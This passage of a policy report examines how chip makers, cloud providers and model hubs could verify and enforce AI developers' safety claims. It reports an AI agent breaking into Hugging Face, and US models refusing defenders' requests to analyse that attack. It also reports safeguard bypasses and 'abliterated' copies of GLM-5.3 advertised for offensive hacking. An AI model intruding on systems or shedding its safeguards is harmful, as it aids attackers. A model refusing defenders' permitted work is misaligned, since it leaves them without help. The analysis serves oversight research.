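Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

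In March, the chip industry's trade association called the Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds now suggests that the company thinks some form of tracking is practical.

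The mechanisms in the table range from products to early ideas.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a GPU | In use on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | The chip is genuine and its configuration is approved |
| Location from signal delay | Built by Nvidia; accuracy in audits unknown | The chip's approximate location |
| Confidential evaluation | Research prototype with a small model | Which test produced which score on which weights |
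| Metering on the chip | Designs only | How much computing the chip performed |
| Proof of training | Research | Which training process produced the weights |
| Operating licences for chips | Foster plans to propose them in 2027 | Whether the chip has permission to run |

Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms rates the readiness of metering as "requires R&D", meaning it's technically plausible but has no working prototype. One design would add up to 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each allowing a limited amount of computing before it needed new authorisation. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This design would be easier to protect physically, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

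Ansari concludes that an international treaty would most need the mechanisms that are least mature, because governments could not rely on each other's cloud providers to report honestly. Hardware rules are practical now partly because few companies make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this advantage could fade during the years needed to develop the missing mechanisms and build them into enough chips.

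## Withholding cloud service or chips

Proof that a developer sold a different model from the one it tested would not by itself make the developer stop. A supplier might be able to make it stop, because developers depend on other companies for chips, computers and access to business customers. The supplier's options range from asking for more evidence to refusing to sell the developer more chips.

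### Seven possible responses

Most of the contract terms a supplier could use exist for other purposes, such as dealing with fraud, hacked accounts and unpaid bills. The standard customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is an example, although a frontier developer may have negotiated its own terms. The table combines that agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated in June, with hosts' control over their own catalogues.

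| Response | What allows it | Speed | Effect on a model already in use | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | The host's freedom not to list a model, or a term in its contract with the developer | Depends on the developer | None | Almost nobody |
| Add filters | The host's control of its own service | Fast, once the filter exists | Changes the host's version only | Customers whose harmless requests it blocks |
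| Limit access | Quotas and preview terms | Fast | Fewer users or requests through that host | Customers who need more |
| Delist the model | The host's contract with the developer | AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it ends a material function, with exceptions | Ends sales through that host | Businesses that built products on the model |
| Suspend the account | Security risk, possible liability or material breach | Immediately, on notice | Stops whatever the developer runs in that account | Everyone who uses the developer's service |
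| Stop renting computers | Termination clause | 30 days at AWS without a reason, sooner with one | Stops the model if the developer serves it from there | Everyone who uses the developer's service |
| Stop selling chips | The vendor's freedom to refuse new orders | Months or years before the developer runs short | None | A cloud provider's other customers, if the vendor refuses the provider |

A host can wait to list a model until the developer provides evidence for its safety claims. Once the model is listed, the host needs a contract term that entitles it to that evidence. AWS makes its customers responsible for following the law and AWS's policies, but none of the clauses on customers' responsibilities entitles AWS to see a developer's test results.

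Hosts can limit access without removing a model. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* warns that quotas may vary by account and that Google might restrict access in some cases, partly to maintain "acceptable use". A host can also keep a model in preview, meaning businesses shouldn't rely on it yet. Microsoft listed Grok 4 on Azure in September 2025, after a delay, and did not make it generally available until February 2026 (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). Companies also use preview labels for ordinary technical reasons, so the label alone doesn't show that Microsoft had safety concerns.

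Delisting a model is harder once customers depend on it. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws a generally available function, so a model still in preview is easier to withdraw. AWS can skip the notice to comply with the law, to deal with an emergency, or to prevent harm to AWS or its services. Harm to the public is not a separate exception, so AWS would have to treat a dangerous model as an emergency to remove it without that notice.

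Suspension is the fastest of the severe responses. AWS can suspend all or part of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, could expose AWS to liability, or materially breaches the agreement. These grounds don't specifically include false safety claims. AWS might argue that a model with a working jailbreak poses a security risk to third parties, but it would struggle to argue that a developer created such a risk by exaggerating how many biologists tested its model.

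AWS can also terminate the whole agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the problem cannot be fixed or a government asks it to. The agreement refers to "requests of governmental entities", so officials would not necessarily need a legal order like the one Anthropic received in June. After an ordinary termination, the customer has 30 days to retrieve its data, which could include a developer's model weights. AWS does not promise those 30 days when it terminates for cause.

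### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft has used its terms against a large customer, though over surveillance rather than a model's safety. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use and announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

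On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the customer's files. The records contained evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services.

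Smith said only that this evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. Some press accounts went further. SecurityWeek reported that the review had found that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Billing and storage records could show that the unit stored a lot of data in the Netherlands, but not what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments.

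A cloud provider investigating a false safety claim would face the same limit. If a developer's employee told a newspaper that the company had skipped a test described in its system card, the provider could not tell from its usage records whether the test had been run. It would need the employee's documents or the developer's permission to examine the logs.

Microsoft's cut-off also came late, 50 days after the article was published, and the unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of publication. A later Guardian report cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft could enforce its rule on its own service, but doing so may only have changed where the data was stored.

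Microsoft avoided a wider shutdown by disabling only specified subscriptions, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A cloud provider could similarly stop a developer from serving one model without disrupting the developer's other work, if that model ran in a separate account.

### Reclaiming rented computers

Elon Musk has publicly claimed the right to withhold computing on safety grounds. In May 2026, his company SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Musk wrote on X that the Anthropic staff he had met impressed him, and that SpaceX would rent computing to companies taking the right steps to ensure that AI was good for humanity. In posts that Willison reproduces, Musk added that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

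It is unclear whether the contract gives SpaceX this right, and Fortune (2026) notes that the condition did not appear in the press release. But SpaceX may not need it, because either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes his promise of a "reasonable off-ramp" for Anthropic.

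Ending this lease would affect a model that people already use. Anthropic planned to use the new capacity mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic could move that work elsewhere only if it found enough chips, and it was very short of them when it signed the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Subscribers had already run into usage limits.

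If Anthropic lost the computers, it would still have Claude's weights and could serve the model on other machines. It would have to choose which customers to serve with its remaining capacity, and it could keep selling the model that worried SpaceX while restricting a harmless one. To stop a particular model, a supplier would need a narrower agreement with the developer.

### Refusing to sell chips

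In October 2026, Bloomberg asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang whether he would stop supplying chips to an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said Nvidia would talk to the company first. He also said that Nvidia's technology was general-purpose and that there was a limit to how far it would judge other companies' use of it.

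Huang did not say what would make a developer unsafe or who would provide the evidence. He thought current fears about AI were overblown, so his threshold is probably high. His caution about judging customers makes sense, because Nvidia would have to rely on a government, an outside tester or the developer itself for evidence.

A refusal would also take a long time to have much effect. The developer could keep using the chips it owned, and could rent Nvidia's chips from a cloud provider unless Nvidia pressed the provider to refuse too. Anthropic already uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. A refusal would mainly affect a developer's next model or its plans to serve more customers, not a dangerous model that was already running.

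Nvidia can refuse future sales, but by its own account it cannot switch off chips it has already sold. Disabling chips remotely would let it act faster, but the company rejects the idea. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Reber was responding to pressure from two governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* explains that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, left open the possibility of remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible vulnerabilities in its H20 chip, which Nvidia was about to resume selling in China. Windows Central pointed out that Reber's post was well timed to reassure Chinese customers. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reject kill switches,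 but its security arguments don't depend on that motive.

Reber mainly argues that anyone who stole the means of controlling a kill switch could use it. A single flaw might let an attacker disable chips in many places at once, and Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. He compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake, kept by the dealer. He also cites the fundamental flaws that researchers found in the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted communications but let the government read them.

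These arguments are strong against a switch that is secret or controlled by a single company, but weaker against one that the buyer knows about, that exists only in the largest data-centre chips, and that needs approval from several independent bodies. The operating licences that Foster plans to propose could work this way. But hackers would still be a danger, and disabling a data centre's chips could harm any hospitals and banks it also serves, as well as the AI developer.

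Reber accepts monitoring software if customers know about it and agree to it. Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some neoclouds, which makes that agreement a condition of doing business but doesn't put a kill switch in the chip.

In July 2025, Huang argued that China's military would not rely on American technology because access to it "could, of course, be limited at any time", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'we don't have to worry'*. This seems to conflict with Reber's position, but the two are consistent if Huang meant future sales and support.

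### How much a threat is worth

A developer is more likely to give in to a supplier if it would lose a lot of money by refusing. The loss depends on how much revenue comes through that supplier, how long the sanction lasts, and how many customers can buy the same model elsewhere:

Loss = share through the supplier × revenue over the period × fraction that cannot move

Suppose that a developer earns $50 billion a year and makes 30% of its sales through one cloud provider, which delists its models for three months. If 80% of those sales can move to other sellers, the calculation is:

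- revenue over three months: $50 billion × 3/12 = $12.5 billion
- sales through the provider: 30% of $12.5 billion = $3.75 billion
- sales that cannot move: 20% of $3.75 billion = $0.75 billion

If none of the sales could move, the developer would lose the full $3.75 billion. These figures are assumptions, not estimates for a real company, but they show how much the loss depends on the share of sales that can move. A provider that handles nearly a third of a developer's sales can threaten only 1.5% of its annual revenue if most customers can go elsewhere.

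Customers also need time to switch. If none could switch in the first month and 80% had switched by the start of the second, the loss would be $1.75 billion. The provider's threat is strongest at the beginning, before customers have signed new contracts and adapted their software.

The developer would compare this loss with the cost of doing what the provider wants. Suppose complying meant delaying a new model by a month and losing 10% of that month's revenue, or about $420 million. A developer that cared only about money would agree to the delay if it thought there was more than a 56% chance of losing $0.75 billion. If the possible loss was $3.75 billion, a chance of about 11% would be enough. A vague threat from a supplier that has never cut anyone off may therefore fail even if being cut off would cost the developer far more than the delay.

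xAI shows how quickly a developer can reduce its dependence on one seller. It joined Amazon's catalogue only in June 2026, with the release that AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes. Two months later, it brought its new flagship model to three large clouds within a week, as it announced in *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) on 19 August, *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) on 21 August and *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) on 26 August. Oracle offers an earlier version, Grok 4.20, according to Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent in OCI Generative AI*.

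If Microsoft delisted Grok 4.6, its customers could use the model on Amazon's or Google's cloud, where xAI announced identical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Some would not have to rewrite much software, because Amazon and Microsoft accept requests in the same two common formats.

Other customers would find it harder to move. A bank may need months to approve a new cloud provider. Some customers must keep their data in one country, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) says they can keep processing within the United States. The service can also differ between providers. Microsoft's *grok-4.6* lists a limit of 200,000 tokens of text at a time, compared with 500,000 in xAI's announcements, so a customer with very long documents might not be able to move from Amazon to Microsoft.

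Nobody outside the companies can put xAI's real figures into the formula, because SpaceX's filing does not disclose how much revenue xAI earns from selling software access to its models, as the newsletter theinnovationattorney points out. Without that total, an outsider cannot calculate any single cloud's share.

A company that supplies a developer's computers can often make a stronger threat than one that resells its models. If 30% of a developer's revenue depended on one supplier's computers and nobody else had spare chips, the developer could move almost none of that revenue elsewhere. Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity in May put it closer to this position with SpaceX than xAI is with any of the clouds that sell Grok. SpaceX would also lose money by cutting Anthropic off, because Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month.

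### Who would hold suppliers to account

Willison objected that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk also controls xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and he has said that SpaceX might need the computers back if computing became scarce. If SpaceX ended the lease and blamed Claude's behaviour, outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason.

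A developer that unfairly lost its computing might get little compensation. AWS's standard agreement excludes liability for lost profits and limits other damages to what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. Under these terms, the developer in the earlier example could not normally recover its $0.75 billion in lost sales, and it would still owe any fees it ran up during a suspension.

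However, suppliers already have much of this power. AWS can close an account for any reason on 30 days' notice. Rules on when a supplier may withhold service or chips over safety concerns could therefore make its decisions less arbitrary. But if governments or customers expected suppliers to police developers, suppliers would probably use this power more often and make more mistakes.

Advance notice would give a developer the chance to correct an error or fix a problem. In a contract clause reproduced by Law Insider, Oracle promises notice before a suspension where practicable and prompt restoration once the customer has resolved the issue. The customer can still get its data in the meantime. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the business software company Workday promises a warning or time to fix the problem before it terminates a contract, unless the breach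 justifies immediate action. Giving notice is dangerous if a model is already helping attackers, so a supplier would need an exception for emergencies. It could limit emergency suspensions to the model or feature concerned and end them once the developer fixed the fault.

Published criteria would make it easier to see whether a supplier was applying its rules fairly. Microsoft's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians is specific enough to check against evidence, but "actions that harm humanity" is too vague. For safety claims, a cloud provider could publish factual grounds for withholding service, such as a developer serving weights whose hash doesn't match the tested version or refusing a test it had agreed to allow. It would be much harder to write a fair rule for deciding that a model was too capable.

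Contract wording can also give a court a standard for reviewing a suspension. An older version of AWS's suspension clause, which ConductAtlas also records, applied if AWS "determined" that a customer was in breach. The current version requires AWS to "reasonably" determine that there is a material breach. Under that version, a developer could argue that AWS's evidence was too weak or the breach too minor.

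An appeal would help only if someone other than the supplier decided it. Microsoft brought in an outside law firm for its review, but chose the firm and made the final decision itself. An independent panel could see the evidence from both sides, including trade secrets that neither would publish. The panel would have to work quickly, because a developer that won after three months would already have lost most of the money in the calculation.

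Suppliers also differ in how much they explain voluntarily. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Microsoft's announcement about Israel but said that neither Google nor Amazon had responded substantively to its requests. If suppliers treat public questions this way, developers and their customers would need a contractual or legal right to be told the reasons for a cut-off.

Competition among suppliers gives developers some protection from unfair treatment because they can switch more easily, but it also helps them escape justified sanctions. A company that rents out scarce computers can put the most pressure on developers, so its customers would most need notice, published criteria and a fast appeal.

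## Model hubs and open weights

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the model runs on computers that Amazon or Anthropic can switch off. A model hub instead gives every user a copy of the weights. Its staff can test the files without asking the developer, and can alter a copy to find out what the model does without its safeguards. If they find a problem, they can stop further downloads but can't recall the copies people already have. Anyone with a copy can also change it and publish the result under a new name.

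Hugging Face is the main global platform for sharing open-weight models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

### What happens when someone uploads a model

Hugging Face mostly records what uploaders claim about their models without testing it, but it does scan the files for malware. Its *Malware Scanning* says that a scanner examines every file each time the uploader makes a change, and that the site warns users about unsafe files. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when a user loads the model. *Third-party scanner* says that such code is not always malicious, so a second scanner, from the security company JFrog, analyses what it would do. Like Microsoft's malware scans, these scans don't test what the model will write.

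The uploader also writes the model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training and test results. The uploader can also name the licence and the "base model", the model that this one modifies. The site displays this information and lets users search by it. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, lists a custom licence on its page for *GLM-5.3*, one of the most capable open models. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the hub can't learn whether anyone obeys it just by displaying it.

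A convincing model card doesn't even show who made the model. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter whose card repeated the original's almost word for word. The files included a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The page recorded 244,000 downloads before it was removed.

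Benchmark scores are the only claims about a model's behaviour that the hub can check at this stage. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says a score can earn a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing program. The badge is good evidence that someone ran the test and got that score. The documentation gives the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A verified GPQA score would be no evidence that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

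Uploaders can also "gate" a model, so that users must request access. By default, Hugging Face grants each request automatically once the user shares some personal information, but the uploader can choose to approve users individually. Gating is therefore a light know-your-customer check, and the uploader decides how strict it is.

After a model is published, the hub relies partly on its users to report problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes how a user can report a model, for example on ethical or legal grounds, which opens a public discussion. Other people can then add evidence, but the discussion may also draw attention to a dangerous model. Hugging Face can remove the files or suspend the account. Its content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits malicious code and content "designed to" damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them.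 These rules concern an upload's purpose, so a moderator can apply them without checking whether the model card is accurate.

Hugging Face can also make a model harder to use without removing it. It had no content policy in 2022, when a user uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. Staff first disabled the online demo and one-click deployment, and later blocked access completely.

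### Safeguards after modification

The safety results on a model card describe the files the developer released, and a modified copy may behave very differently. Anthropic measured the difference for GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After Anthropic removed the safeguards, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. Developers call models altered in this way "abliterated".

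*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a similar figure from an uploader, who claims that the abliterated GLM-5.3 they created refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The two tests may have used different requests, so the close match could be a coincidence.

The original model's safeguards were also weaker than its refusal rate suggests. Without altering the weights, Anthropic bypassed them 64% of the time with one method and 92% with another.

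Losing these safeguards matters because GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, it wrote working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has been calling for regulation. But the US government's testers at CAISI had already reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. Tom's Hardware points out that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a useful speed also takes a lot of computing power, which probably excludes most hobbyists but not a criminal group that can rent the machines.

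### Choosing which models to test

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Testing each one for an hour would require:

- 3 million models × 1 hour = 3 million machine-hours
- 3 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 342 machines running all year

With one chip per machine, this would total only about 4% of the 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a frontier training run. But the largest models need many chips, and an hour allows only a shallow test. At the speed of the small Llama model in the Cambridge experiment, one GPU could produce about 1,800 answers of 400 tokens in an hour. A hub could use these answers to estimate how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, but not to find out what a skilled attacker could do with it.

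Reviewers would be scarcer than machines. Spending ten minutes on each model's results would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 full-time staff for a year. Hugging Face had just over two million models when *Economies of Open Intelligence* appeared in December 2025, and it added roughly 110,000 a month over the next nine months. Testing only the new models would keep about 150 machines busy, not counting repeat tests when uploaders change their files.

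A hub therefore has to choose which models to check. Download counts show which models could affect the most people, but under that ranking a model becomes a priority only after many people have it, as happened with the fake Privacy Filter. A hacking model with 20 downloads could also do more harm than a translation model with 20 million. The displayed counts are imprecise enough that *Economies of Open Intelligence* used its own measure.

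Capability is a better guide to the possible damage. On a harder Anthropic test, in which a model had to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. Two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never did. A hub worried about cyberattacks should therefore examine modified copies of GLM-5.3 before those of the other two. To set priorities this way, it would have to test the leading original models thoroughly or use outside results such as Anthropic's.

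The hub could test an original model in depth and check mainly whether each modified copy still has its safeguards, because a copy usually keeps most of the original's abilities. The model card's "base model" field would identify many copies, but uploaders fill it in themselves and could leave it blank. Matching file hashes would miss modified copies, because any alteration changes the hash. Since the hub holds both models, it could instead compare their weights directly and look for models that differ only slightly.

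Even filtering by tag makes the task manageable. Stokel-Walker found that more than 6,500 models on the site in July, about 0.2% of the total, had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. With 27 machines, the hub could test each of these models for an hour in about ten days. If it removed models after testing, uploaders would soon learn to omit the tags, so the hub would also need to compare weights.

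### The removal of a modified GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* cites a report by the cybersecurity publication Hive Security that the model was removed for breaching the content policy. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and left similar ones up.

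The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models also remained on the site, including a modified GLM-5.3 that, according to its page, was "built for offensive cybersecurity" and had produced working ransomware in tests. The reports don't show how many people had already downloaded the removed files or whether anyone published them again.

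The policy's wording may explain part of the inconsistency. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the uploader designed it for attacks, but advertising it for that purpose comes close. The wording doesn't explain why other models with similar descriptions stayed up. A rule based on advertising is also easy to avoid, because an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. A rule based on tests would be harder to avoid. For example, Hugging Face could restrict any copy of a highly capable model that answers most requests to write malware, regardless of its description.

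When one hub removes models, users can also move them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, after users had made non-consensual pornography with such models. 404 Media found that users had organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short time before it removed their work. Such notice is fair to a developer whose model runs on a cloud, but on a hub it gives people time to make copies.

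### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. A year earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls his view that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI".

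Nvidia promised to keep the hub neutral. Jensen Huang said it would accept open models from every developer, support competing chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. But The Indian Express notes that commenters on social media thought Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face, and expects to do so in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions may not lead to any action.

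Nvidia's promises concern competition more than safety. Huang did say Nvidia could help improve the hub's "safety" and "model evaluation". Nvidia has the chips for large-scale testing, but he did not commit to testing any particular models or say what would happen to those that failed. Hive Security found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the removal of GLM-5.3.

The purchase has also encouraged people to make more copies. Qazinform reports that bloggers urged users to download their favourite models, including GLM-5.3, in case the site closed or restricted access. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Every extra copy of a model protects researchers against losing it, but also makes removing it later less effective.

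### What openness makes possible and what it rules out

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 illustrates the case for open weights. Anthropic didn't need Z.ai's permission to run the tests, remove the safeguards or publish the results. Z.ai could not do the same with Claude, because its weights are not public. Brundage and colleagues' concern that developers influence the timing and scope of outside assessments hardly applies when anyone can download the model. Critics can also check Anthropic's figures on the same weights, even years later, whereas a closed model may no longer be available.

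This access helps with claims about capabilities and safeguards, but not with claims about which tests Z.ai ran before release.

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that leading American models refused to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, thought developers should instead give vetted users more access. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, but only after the attack.

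The break-in also showed that a hub's own security matters to verification. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. If an attacker replaced a popular model's files, users could detect the change by comparing the files' hash with one the developer had published elsewhere.

The case against open weights is that outsiders can find a danger that nobody can remove. After Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone and add a classifier before restoring it. Z.ai could publish a safer GLM-5.3, but attackers could keep using the old one. Hugging Face could delete every version on its site, but this wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

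Taking down models without safeguards may still slow some people down. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but this was different from offering the finished models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, replied in effect that such a model simply answers questions and that its users need not intend harm. Both can be right, and a hub that removes these models inconveniences legitimate researchers as well as unskilled attackers. This trade-off gets worse for the public as the underlying models become more capable.

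For a weak model, the free outside checks are probably worth more than the ability to recall it. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the important tests have to happen before publication, because published weights cannot be recalled. Developers already commonly use gating on Hugging Face to give people early access to research models before a wider release. Hugging Face could ask developers of the most capable models to use gating to give independent testers access for a few weeks. The developer would have to agree to wait for the results, and one that refused could publish the weights on another site.

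## Why an intermediary would check, or would not

A company has a financial reason to test a safety claim if:

chance that the claim is false × chance that the test catches it × loss avoided > cost of the test

Suppose a cloud provider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's claim is false. A test would catch a false claim half the time, and catching it would avoid a loss of $100 million. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million = $10 million, so a $3 million test is worth buying if the provider would bear the whole loss. But much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. If the provider would bear only $20 million of the loss, its expected benefit is $2 million, which is less than the test costs. It would have to bear at least $30 million for the test to pay for itself.

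Finding a fault can also cost the provider sales. If the provider would bear $40 million of the loss but give up $15 million in profit by withdrawing the model, it gains $25 million on net from catching a false claim. With a 10% chance of catching one, the test's expected value is $2.5 million, again less than it costs.

When several clouds sell the same model, each may wait for another to test it. For example, three providers might each stand to lose $20 million, and a test that costs $3 million might be worth $2 million to each of them. None would buy the test alone, but if they split the bill, each would pay $1 million for that $2 million benefit.

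### Who pays when a claim is false

Cloud contracts leave the provider with little of the loss if a customer's model causes harm. The standard AWS agreement limits what AWS owes its customers and requires them to compensate AWS if a third party sues over their use of the service. A developer that serves its model from rented machines on these terms would pay for most such lawsuits itself, as long as it had the money. The contracts under which clouds resell frontier models are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how Amazon and Anthropic, for example, would divide the cost of a disaster.

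The indemnities that AI companies advertise to customers mainly concern copyright. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products if someone sued them over text or code the products generated. A promise like this doesn't help a hospital if an attacker uses a model to break into its network.

A contract could instead reward checking by requiring the developer to pay the cloud provider a fixed sum for each safety claim that turned out to be false. The two companies would need to word the claims precisely enough for an arbitrator to judge, which would be easier for "we tested these weights" than for "this model is safe".

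Concern for its reputation gives a provider more reason to test claims about offensive content than claims about dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot on Azure praises Hitler, a customer can take a screenshot, and Microsoft's name is on the service. But if a model on Azure helps someone plan a biological attack over several months, investigators may never learn which model it was. Microsoft's published warnings about Grok fit this pattern.

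Product-liability law could make intermediaries pay more for harm caused by defective AI products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and against the importer or authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name the company that supplied the product. An online platform can become liable if it presents the product in a way that leads consumers to think the platform is selling it. Under the directive, individuals can claim for injury and for damage to private property or data, but businesses cannot claim for their own losses.

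American courts have not settled how far product-liability law applies to AI. In one case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google, a cloud provider, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. The complaint alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app, which is much more than renting out computers. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

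The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm, a claim that depends on what Google knew. A host that tests a model, finds a serious fault and sells the model anyway may therefore face more legal risk than one that never tested it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a website that hosts illegal content can lose its protection from liability once it knows about the content, but not merely because it searched for such content in good faith. A comparable rule for safety tests would remove one reason for clouds and model hubs to avoid testing models.

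### Importers, distributors and representatives in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires three kinds of intermediary between developer and user to carry out checks. An importer is an EU company that puts an AI system on the EU market under a non-EU company's name. A distributor is any other company in the supply chain, apart from the developer, that makes the system available. An authorised representative is an EU company or person that agrees in writing to act for a non-EU developer.

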